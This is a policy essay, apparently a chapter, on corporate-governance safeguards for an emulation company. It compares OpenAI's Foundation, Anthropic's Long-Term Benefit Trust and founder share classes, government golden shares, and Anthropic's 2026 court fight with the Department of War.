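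So far the optimists have been right about commitments whose timing outsiders can check, and the committee's two delays support their view. The pessimists are probably right that the Foundation will not use its greatest power, replacing the company's board, while the same people fill most seats on both boards. It is less clear which side is right about the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety, because an attorney general would have to prove what directors were thinking about when they voted.

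### Removal, amendment and enforcement at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation has strong formal powers of removal. It can replace the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But no outsider can vote out the Foundation's own directors, and the employees could still threaten to leave. An emulation company should go much further than clause 14 and allow no more than one or two people to sit on both boards.

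The company cannot easily undo these rules, but the Foundation can. Under clause 2, the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock, and the approval rights in clause 7 would lapse with it. Giving up the stock is not on the list of events that require 21 days' notice, although it would presumably count as a change of control. The parent of an emulation company should need the consent of an enforcer who sits on neither board before it can give up its controlling shares.

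OpenAI's arrangement improves on ordinary nonprofit control most in its enforcement, because OpenAI made specific commitments to two attorneys general, one of whom has a signed contract that names the court for disputes. But they won those terms because OpenAI needed their agreement to restructure. An emulation project that chose a nonprofit parent from the start would have no reason to negotiate with an attorney general. Its founders would have to write the deadlines, reports and notice periods into the charter, and give someone the right and the money to sue if the project doesn't comply.

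## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work, and who can overrule it?

The founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, set up a trust instead of a nonprofit parent. The trust owns a single share in the company and uses it to elect four of the seven directors. It protects Anthropic well from outside investors but less well from the founders, who gained a majority of the general shareholder vote when the company went public in November 2026. The founders can apparently overrule the trust if enough employees side with them.

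### The 2023 design

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company. The trust received a new class of stock, Class T, which let it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

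Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could weigh its mission against profit, but shareholders still chose the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, presents the trust as a supplement to that legal form. The number of directors the trust could elect would grow in stages as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority by 2027. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

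Class T stock has no claim on profits, so the trust, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, loses no money when the company's value falls. The trustees can therefore judge a dangerous product without considering the trust's finances. But the stock also gives the trust no income, so someone else has to pay if the trustees want their own investigators or lawyers.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* focused on this provision and argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked, since the company had published neither the size of the supermajority nor the trust agreement.

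### Class T and Class F

Anthropic rearranged its shares before the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the American securities regulator in October, describes five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
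| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The general vote decides most shareholder business and elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If the founders agree, their Class F shares alone decide that vote. Selling more Class A stock does not change this, because Class F always counts for 50.1%. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the change, so those who lost influence had a chance to refuse.

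The founders can give away most of their shares and stay in control. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. A founder who gave away 98% would keep the same say over Class F. The founders may also keep some of the votes attached to the donated shares. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that two irrevocable proxies filed with the prospectus let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares belonging to charities.

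A majority of the founders who remain in their joint company decides how Class F votes. If there is no majority, Class F's votes split in the same proportion as Class A's. For example, if the founders deadlock over a board candidate whom 60% of Class A votes support, Class F casts 60% of its 50.1 points for her, or about 30. Class A adds another 30, so she receives 60% of the total, as if Class F did not exist. This gives the founders a reason to resolve disagreements in private, since a deadlock would leave the decision to the public shareholders.

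Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still in the joint company. Until then it keeps its full weight, so if four founders left, any two of the remaining three could cast 50.1% of the general vote. If an emulation company copied this rule, two people could control it decades after its founding, even if neither owned much of it.

After Class F lapses, the board becomes staggered. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, explains that the directors will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Seven directors would split into two groups of two and one of three. While the trust exists, a hostile buyer with most of the Class A shares could elect only three of the seven. If the trust had also ended, the buyer could replace at most three directors at one annual election and would have to wait until the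 next one to gain a majority.

### The disputed fourth seat

The trust has a majority on the board, with four of seven seats, but it does not fully control one of the four, which belongs to a "designated" director. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat and refer the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

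Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, a co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, which can contest one of the trust's appointments. Nasdaq would normally expect independent directors to do the committee's work, but KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies for an exemption because the trust controls most of the board. The trust's power therefore helped put a founder on the committee.

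Suppose the trustees wanted to remove the chief executive, which would take four votes on the board. If three of their directors agreed and the three whom the founders elected refused, the designated director would decide. If that director sided with the chief executive, the trustees could try to replace the director, but the committee could send both the removal and the replacement to the employees. Without the committee's cooperation, then, the trustees can be sure of choosing only three directors, one short of a majority.

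OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023 and overruled the board anyway by threatening to leave. Anthropic's rule at least gives employees a say before they resort to that, and the trustees would know from the start that they had to persuade the staff. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive, and if Anthropic's did the same, as they might, a trust that needs their support would struggle to restrain popular executives.

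If employees are to have a say over one seat, the simplest remedy for an emulation company is to have the trust elect five of the seven directors. The trust then keeps four whom nobody else can contest.

### Changing or ending the trust

The charter in force before the listing gave nobody the power to take away the trust's Class T share. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an early version, concluded that Class T would last until the trust chose to convert it, and that the company could not disempower the trust before then. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, LessWrong contributor loops (2026) similarly found that under a later version, converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. loops inferred that any means of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement.

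Before the listing, overruling the trust reportedly required 85% of shareholders' voting power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that after the listing the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That summary does not specify how large a majority of employees they need. Stokel-Walker describes changing the structure as very difficult because several parties have to agree.

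The old threshold still gives a useful way to measure what Class F is worth. Assume that 85% of all votes could dissolve the trust and that Class F counted towards the total. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points from Class A, which has 49.9 points in all:

(85 − 50.1) / 49.9 = 0.699

The seven founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes to dissolve the trust, and they hold some of those votes themselves. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. The founders' roughly 1.7 billion shares would be about a tenth of the company. Roughly a third of all shares are non-voting Class N shares held by Amazon, Google and the fund, so the founders' portion of the voting Class A shares would be closer to 15%. On these rough figures, they could dissolve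 the trust with the support of about 65% of the other Class A votes.

Outside investors could not dissolve the trust without the founders. Even if every Class A holder voted for dissolution, they would have only 49.9% of the vote, short of the required 85%. If the founders voted for dissolution, opponents would need just over 30% of Class A to block it. Had the rule excluded Class F, holders of a little more than 15% of Class A could have blocked dissolution, and the founders would have had no advantage beyond the shares they owned.

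Both the 85% rule and the rule Mowshowitz describes therefore make the founders' agreement valuable, but they give different people the deciding vote. Public shareholders would mostly ask what the trust cost them. Employees might care more about the mission, and many presumably joined because of it. They also depend on the founders for their jobs and promotions, and Rijo notes that they lose their voting stock if they join a competitor. A secret ballot would reduce the pressure on them, but it would not help much if the executives controlled what they knew about the dispute.

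An emulation company should not count the votes of people the trust supervises towards the threshold for overriding it. It could require consent from both an outside enforcer and a large majority of shareholders who hold no office in the company. A failed trust could still be corrected, but a chief executive who wanted to remove the trustees would have to convince people who did not work for him.

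### The trust's record

The trust has used its powers mainly to appoint people, sometimes slowly. By October 2026, as loops worked out partly by elimination, its choices on the board were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan joined in April, the trust's choices held four of the seven seats. The other director it had chosen, Jay Kreps, resigned in May after two years, and his seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October.

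The vacancy left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust went without the majority it was entitled to for at least five months before the listing, while Anthropic was settling how much power its founders would have. Recruiting a good director can take that long, and nobody has shown that the trustees delayed on purpose. But a charter could set a deadline of, say, 90 days, after which an outside body would fill the seat.

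The trust has also had trouble keeping its five seats full, and Zinner reports that one was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October, less than a month before the listing (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had welcomed for expertise in law and international affairs, was no longer a trustee by then.

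Two of the four trustees who would face a newly public company had been in office for less than six months. Such turnover can easily erase what their predecessors knew about the company, leaving the executives with more knowledge of its history than the trustees. Board members of Danish industrial foundations also tend to be eminent outsiders, but many supervise firms whose products and risks have changed little in decades.

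Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to the nominating committee on which Daniela Amodei sits. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. If a trust with four members splits two against two, it cannot fill the fifth seat that would break the tie. The Tata trustees fell out over who should keep a seat and ended up in front of government ministers. Staggered terms of several years and an odd number of trustees in office would make such a deadlock less likely.

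Besides choosing directors, the trustees advise the board and Anthropic's leadership, but they cannot give orders. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees also contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires. The commentary would be a good place for trustees to disagree publicly with the executives, if they were willing.

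### Secrecy, expertise and the founders

On 22 October 2026, outsiders still had to take the trust largely on faith. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque and noted that Anthropic was courting investors without disclosing the rules that governed the trust. Two weeks earlier, *Anthropic's corporate structure* had asked the company to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might restrict how the trust chose directors.

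Four days after the *Journal* article, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus, so the public can now check the trust's terms, which critics had complained nobody could do. But the filing came more than three years after Anthropic announced the trust, and only when the company needed the public's money. Rijo's inventory of the filed documents lists a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. Companies usually end voting agreements when they list, so its absence may no longer matter. An emulation company might stay private for thirty years, so its founders should commit to publishing the trust's terms on the first day.

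The criticism about expertise remains. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The current trustees know about health charities, diplomacy, central banking and physics, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, was, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government and is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

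Anthropic's defenders could reply that the trustees' job is to choose directors, and that a central banker may be better prepared for this than a computer scientist. That reply would be stronger if the directors had the technical expertise the trustees lack, but the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, a drug company executive, and Liddell, a former finance chief and White House official. Narasimhan has relevant experience of how a regulated industry tests dangerous products, but neither man could easily tell from a technical report what Anthropic's researchers had left out. At an emulation company, at least one trustee and one director should be able to read the operating logs themselves.

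It is also unclear who would stop a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general explicitly lets OpenAI's safety committee halt a release. Anthropic's trust would have to persuade the company's directors to intervene, or replace them, and the model might already be public by then.

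The listing strengthened the critics' case about the founders. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped to select the first ones. He said their involvement might preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Since then the founders have gained 50.1% of the general vote, and one of them sits on the committee that reviews the designated director. According to KSL, the prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be, but a trust is meant to protect the mission in case they are not, or in case they change.

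Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite danger, that trustees who cannot be stopped may harm both investors and the mission. Fortune (2026) reported in June that they prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's. The main difference they saw was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Their argument depends on investors keeping that power. If the founders now have to agree, investors have lost much of the protection that made the model attractive to Fried and Reiter, and the founders have gained a veto over ending the trust.

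Anthropic defends the provisions for a future without Class T in its prospectus, saying they are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If somebody who did not share the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit, but this is a weak fallback because courts seldom second-guess how directors balance that benefit against profit. The general argument for flexibility is stronger, because nobody has run a company like this before, and an arrangement that its founders could never repair might fail in a way they did not foresee. However, this does not mean that the founders should decide when to repair it.

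### Investors, founders and the limits of the trust

Anthropic's structure protects it from investor control about as well as a listed company's can. According to Zinner's account of the prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google owns 13.4%, and neither stake carries an ordinary vote. As long as the founders agreed among themselves, a hedge fund could buy every Class A share on the market and still not elect a director. Lenders took control of MPower by buying its stock, but they could not do the same at Anthropic. They could still attach conditions to their loans and contracts. Anthropic's suppliers have such rights, although there is no evidence that they have used them to push the company away from its mission.

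Governments can also influence a company without owning shares in it. The Department of War owned no shares in Anthropic when the two clashed in 2026, and nothing in Class T or Class F would have prevented the clash.

The trust has only partial powers of removal. It can dismiss three of its directors freely. If all four of its directors agree, they can dismiss the chief executive, but he would probably stay on the board because the founders elect three directors themselves. He would then still attend the meetings at which his successor reported, and would still share control of Class F. In an emulation company, this would be dangerous if he also had friends among the engineers who kept the operating passwords. A founder dismissed by the board for breaking the charter should lose both his board seat and his part in any special share.

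The trust can probably resist rule changes from everyone except the founders and employees acting together. Early warning might help it to do so. The older charter required Anthropic to tell the trust at least five days before anyone transferred stock carrying half the votes or more, and loops found that the trust also had to receive notice before the company transferred a sufficiently capable model. An emulation company could adopt the second rule for brain scans. Five days' notice would give trustees time to meet, but they couldn't recover a copy of a scan once it had left the company, so the company should also need the trust's consent before it transfers one.

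Enforcement is the weakest part of the structure. Lawyers who explained the trust in 2023 wrote that the company could enforce it, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. But the trust exists to supervise the company and resist stockholders, so both have reasons not to enforce it if it neglects its duties. The trust's purpose, advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", is also nearly as broad as the emulation trust purpose that would leave an enforcer with nothing definite to prove.

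The trust is not well placed to sue the company either. Now that Anthropic is listed, a shareholder needs only $2 million of stock to sue over the directors' balancing duty, or about 22,500 Class A shares at the 20 November closing price of $88.91. The trust's one share has no claim on profits and no market price, so the trust cannot bring such a suit alone, even though it exists to protect Anthropic's mission. An emulation company could cheaply enable its trust to sue by giving it a few million dollars' worth of ordinary shares. The trust would have to keep the shares, and the trustees could not benefit from them.

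## What can a government do with a golden share, and what can it do without one?

A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, vetoes or appointment rights out of proportion to the share's economic value. In company law it resembles Anthropic's Class T share, but a government can also pass laws, refuse permits and send inspectors. A government might accept a golden share in an emulation company to keep out foreign buyers and then use it to run the company, or it might find that its other powers are enough without a share.

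### A £1 share and a list of vetoes

The British government made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when it sold state-owned companies to the public but wanted a say in who bought them next. It typically kept one share with a face value of £1, and the company's articles of association listed the decisions that needed the government's consent. The Independent's *BAA under threat if court rules against golden share* reports that the government kept a veto over changes of control at companies it considered strategically important, including the weapons maker BAE Systems and National Grid. The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* reports that 25 British companies had such shares in 2003, and that the rights included blocking asset sales and determining the nationality of directors.

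A veto protects a company only if ministers want to use it. The British government held a golden share in the carmaker Jaguar that was due to expire at the end of 1990. In October 1989, while Jaguar's managers were negotiating an alliance with General Motors, ministers gave up the share early, and Ford bought the company. If the founders of an emulation company gave a ministry a veto over foreign takeovers, the ministry could still approve one, for example because the buyer had promised to build a factory.

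### The European test

European Union law lets investors from one member country buy companies in another, and golden shares can discourage such purchases. In 2002 and 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled on schemes in five countries and accepted only Belgium's.

Belgium held golden shares in two gas companies, Distrigaz and the pipeline operator SNTC. According to Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *EU Corporate Law Developments Newsletter* (2002), the companies had to give notice before they sold, pledged or changed strategic infrastructure, and the government could then object. The government could also appoint two board representatives, who could propose cancelling decisions that went against national energy policy. The representatives had to act within tight time limits, and courts could review the outcome. The golden shares gave the government no power over who bought stock in either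 company.

Under France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, investors needed the economy minister's approval before their holdings passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the capital or votes (Mondaq, 2002). The minister could also stop Elf from selling its majority stakes in four subsidiaries.

Both governments argued that they needed these powers to secure fuel supplies in a crisis, and the Court accepted that aim. France lost because investors could not tell when the minister would refuse them. European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on ‘golden shares’* quotes the Court's objection to "a lack of precision" and to the minister's wide discretion. According to Agence Europe, a scheme must restrict investors no more than its aim requires, treat nationals and other Europeans alike, rest on objective criteria that companies know in advance, and give companies a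 right of appeal.

In May 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's golden share in BAA, which owned Heathrow and other airports. BAA needed the government's consent to wind itself up or sell an airport, and nobody could acquire more than 15% of the voting shares, according to the Court's *Opinion delivered by Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo* (2003). Britain argued that these were private rules that any company could adopt. The Court disagreed, because ministers had used their public powers to put them in BAA's articles. Spain lost the same day over its rules for Telefónica, Repsol and other companies, although the Court's adviser had proposed dismissing that case. In 2006 a consortium led by the Spanish builder Ferrovial bought BAA.

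A Belgian-style share would suit an emulation company better than a French one. Under it, a minister might have 21 days to object to sending a brain scan abroad, would have to give a reason from a published list, and could lose in court. But the Belgian scheme was narrow partly because energy policy covers only some of what a pipeline company does. Almost everything an emulation company did could affect national security, so a government representative who could challenge decisions on that ground could challenge nearly all of them. The Court was also protecting investors' freedom to buy shares, and did not consider whether a government might use the company for its own ends.

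### US Steel, veto by veto

Japan's Nippon Steel spent a year and a half trying to buy US Steel, despite opposition from the steelworkers' union. The American government can block foreign takeovers on security grounds, and Spotlight PA (2025) reports that the threat of a permanent block forced Nippon to promise more investment and add a golden share to the deal. President Donald Trump approved it in June 2025. The government used its power to block takeovers, which requires no shares, to obtain a share with much wider powers.

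Such shares are rare in the United States. S&P Global quotes David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, who said it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explains that this one lets the government appoint and remove one director and block certain decisions. The administration published its own list of them, as Boak and Levy (2025), in *Trump administration offers details of its ‘golden share’ in US Steel deal*, reported. An emulation company that accepted the same vetoes would give up a great deal:

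| US Steel needs consent to | At an emulation company, the holder could |
|---|---|
| Cut or delay promised investment | Set how fast the company builds scanners and data centres |
| Move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad | Keep the company under its own laws |
| Change its name | Do little of consequence |
| Move production or jobs abroad | Decide in which countries emulations run |
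| Close or idle plants, apart from normal temporary stoppages | Stop the directors from shutting down a data centre |
| Buy competing American businesses | Decide whether the company may absorb a rival |
| Make certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing | Influence whom the company hires and whose chips it buys |

The veto on idling plants would be the most dangerous of these. If a board discovered someone misusing the emulations, it might want to switch off the machines at once, but it would first have to ask the government, which might be the customer misusing them.

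The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that the charter requires written consent from Trump or his representative for as long as he is president. Federal agencies take over the vetoes only when he leaves office. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) chose William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, to exercise the vetoes and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, as the government's director. Unless Trump decides otherwise, both men lose these roles if they stop working for the government, so Shapiro's seat depends on his government job even though he owes his duties as a director to US Steel.

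The first reported use of the golden share came three months after the deal closed, in a dispute over where US Steel processed steel that had nothing to do with who owned the company. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay about 800 workers there. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and the company dropped the plan. Fortune (2025) described the reversal as a further step in the government's control over private industrial decisions. In December US Steel announced it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City to meet demand, so the plant may have had a commercial future anyway.

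A veto meant to block foreign buyers also gives a government influence over daily business if it covers routine decisions. A takeover bid may come once in twenty years, but questions about plants, suppliers and staff come up every month, and each time the company needs consent, the government can ask for something in return. Managers soon learn to consult the government before they decide anything. At Granite City a phone call was apparently enough to influence the company, and such informal pressure leaves a court with very little to review.

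### China's one-per-cent stakes

China's government buys small stakes in internet companies, typically 1% of a subsidiary, along with a seat on the subsidiary's board. In April 2020 an investor backed by the state's internet regulator paid about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company. The investor could then appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and some future fundraising. A year later a state-backed investor took 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and chose one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance said the stake did not affect TikTok.

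The government could already order both companies to delete posts. A director hears about plans early and can object before the company announces them, so outsiders may never learn that the government intervened. This power reaches further into daily work than most of the US Steel vetoes. At an emulation company, a veto over content could cover which people the company copies and what the copies are allowed to say.

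Founders might accept such an investor because it asks for so small a share of the company. One per cent of the billion-dollar emulation company would cost $10 million, which is little for a ministry but tempting to a start-up between funding rounds. The charter should therefore require the enforcer's consent before any government body receives a board seat or a veto, however small its stake.

### Public stakes in AI companies

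Some American politicians want public stakes in AI companies so that citizens share in the profits. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the summer of 2026. It would claim 50% of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from chip manufacturers to developers, and pay every American an annual sum. A few weeks later, according to the Financial Times, Sam Altman proposed to Trump administration officials that the government receive a stake in OpenAI, reportedly 5%, worth about $43 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. Both ideas were still proposals in early November.

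A government can collect income without gaining control. Fortune reports that an $8.9 billion deal made the U.S. government the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China, an arrangement that involved no shares. The Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's output. That stake is harder to classify, because managers who depend on the guarantee will listen to the department regardless of how it votes its shares.

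Under the first proposal, if the government received 5% of the emulation company as Class B shares, it would hold $50 million of stock and no votes. Under the second, it would take half of each class, including one million of the two million Class A shares. The purpose trust that used to own all the Class A shares could then no longer elect a director without the government's agreement. The founders should resist the second proposal but could safely offer the non-voting shares. Even those would give the government a reason to favour rapid growth, though, because its dividends would fall if the company refused to rent out its emulations.

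### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. In 2025 it belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech, and the Dutch state owned none of it. On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for securing supplies in an emergency. In a statement on 12 October, his ministry cited serious failings in how Nexperia was run and a threat to Europe's supply of chips. His order allowed him to block or reverse decisions that could harm Nexperia's future as a European business, while normal production continued.

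A separate court case went further. On 1 October, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, at the request of Nexperia executives. Within a week the court had appointed a director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the shares under independent management. Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer vote its shares. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

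Other governments also influenced the result. According to court papers, American officials told their Dutch counterparts in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to be exempt from US trade restrictions. China answered the Dutch order by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in place.

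An emulation company based in the Netherlands could guard against capture by its executives by using the Dutch court against any who broke its charter. The court suspended a chief executive within a day, whereas OpenAI's directors could not make a dismissal last a week. But the court can also strip an owner of its votes in a week, and it could do this to a purpose trust if a minister and a few executives persuaded the judges that the trustees were endangering the company.

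### Emergency orders and nationalisation

Many governments have laws like the Dutch one. The American Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. In April 2025 the British Parliament took a single day to pass a law allowing ministers to direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close its blast furnaces. Ministers could then decide whether the furnaces kept running, though the owner still held its shares.

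Nationalisation transfers the shares as well. An American president cannot order it alone. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, which protects investors better than it protects a trust's purpose. If the government bought out the emulation company at its full value, the purpose trust would receive $20 million for its Class A shares. The trust could spend the money on dementia research or give it to charity, but would have no say in what the emulations did next.

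### Anthropic and the Department of War

A government can also press a company by threatening its sales. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the breakdown of relations between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

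On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

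The judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond before acting. The law behind the designation deals with sabotage by an adversary, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Anthropic had no means of altering or switching off Claude once the department had installed it. The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. The official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

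Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. The department had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and only the federal appeal court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review that exclusion. The court ruled against the company by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. The majority found ample support for the exclusion. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a disagreement over its use in a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether it would work when needed. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

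The two courts disagree about the government's motives, but they were reviewing different measures under different laws. Lin was reviewing the public ban on all business with military contractors, which is much easier to see as a punishment than a decision about what the department itself buys. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree. In the meantime, a court victory may change little in practice. After Lin's ruling, a senior official insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’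 despite court ruling*.

For the founders of an emulation company, the most important part of the case is how the appeal court read the law. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that under the majority's reading a supplier can be a risk because of what it does, even if it has no bad intent. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. Suppose a company's charter forbids it to run an emulation without the consent of the person scanned. The company would have to build that refusal into its systems, and on the majority's reading the refusal could justify excluding it from military work.

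Exclusion would hurt a company by taking away a customer, but it would not give the government control of the company. A company that had capped each customer's share of its computing could probably survive it. An order under the Defense Production Act would be worse, because the company would have to serve the government on the government's terms. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with such an order but did not issue one, so no court has decided whether the Act can override a supplier's limits on how its product is used.

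### What a charter can do against a state

A charter is most useful against a government that asks for cooperation instead of ordering it. Directors who are free to agree often do so quietly, as US Steel's managers appear to have done over Granite City. If the charter forbids them to give an official a board seat, a veto or access to the brain scans, they have to refuse, and the government must either give up or issue a formal order. A formal order has a date, a legal basis and an author, and a judge can review it. Anthropic won its first case largely because the government had put poor reasons in writing.

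Sometimes a government will demand a golden share before granting an approval the company needs. The founders can try to negotiate a Belgian-style share that covers listed assets, such as the scans, and excludes any decision to stop running emulations. The share should be held by an office with published procedures, not a named politician. The holder should have to give written reasons for any objection within a fixed time, with silence counting as consent, and the company should be able to appeal to a court.

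The share should also expire, say after five years, unless both sides agree to renew it. Expiry matters more for emulation than for steel, because a ministry might obtain its share when an emulation company owns a few microscopes and still hold it thirty years later, when the company can run human minds.

The charter could require the directors to publish any government request for access or influence within a month, unless the law forbids it. This is riskier, because a company that follows such a rule should expect retaliation. By Lin's account, Anthropic's openness provoked the government. But its openness also brought it support from former judges, retired military officers and employees of its competitors, who all filed briefs on its side. An emulation company would not get such help if its dispute stayed secret.

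The company can normally challenge an order in court, but its directors may not want to. American courts seldom let a shareholder sue the government over harm to the company, so a purpose trust that holds the shares could not easily sue in their place. The charter can require the directors to contest any order that conflicts with the duties it lists, and let the enforcer sue them if they comply without contesting it. It should also set aside money for the case, because a government can afford to litigate for longer than a start-up can.

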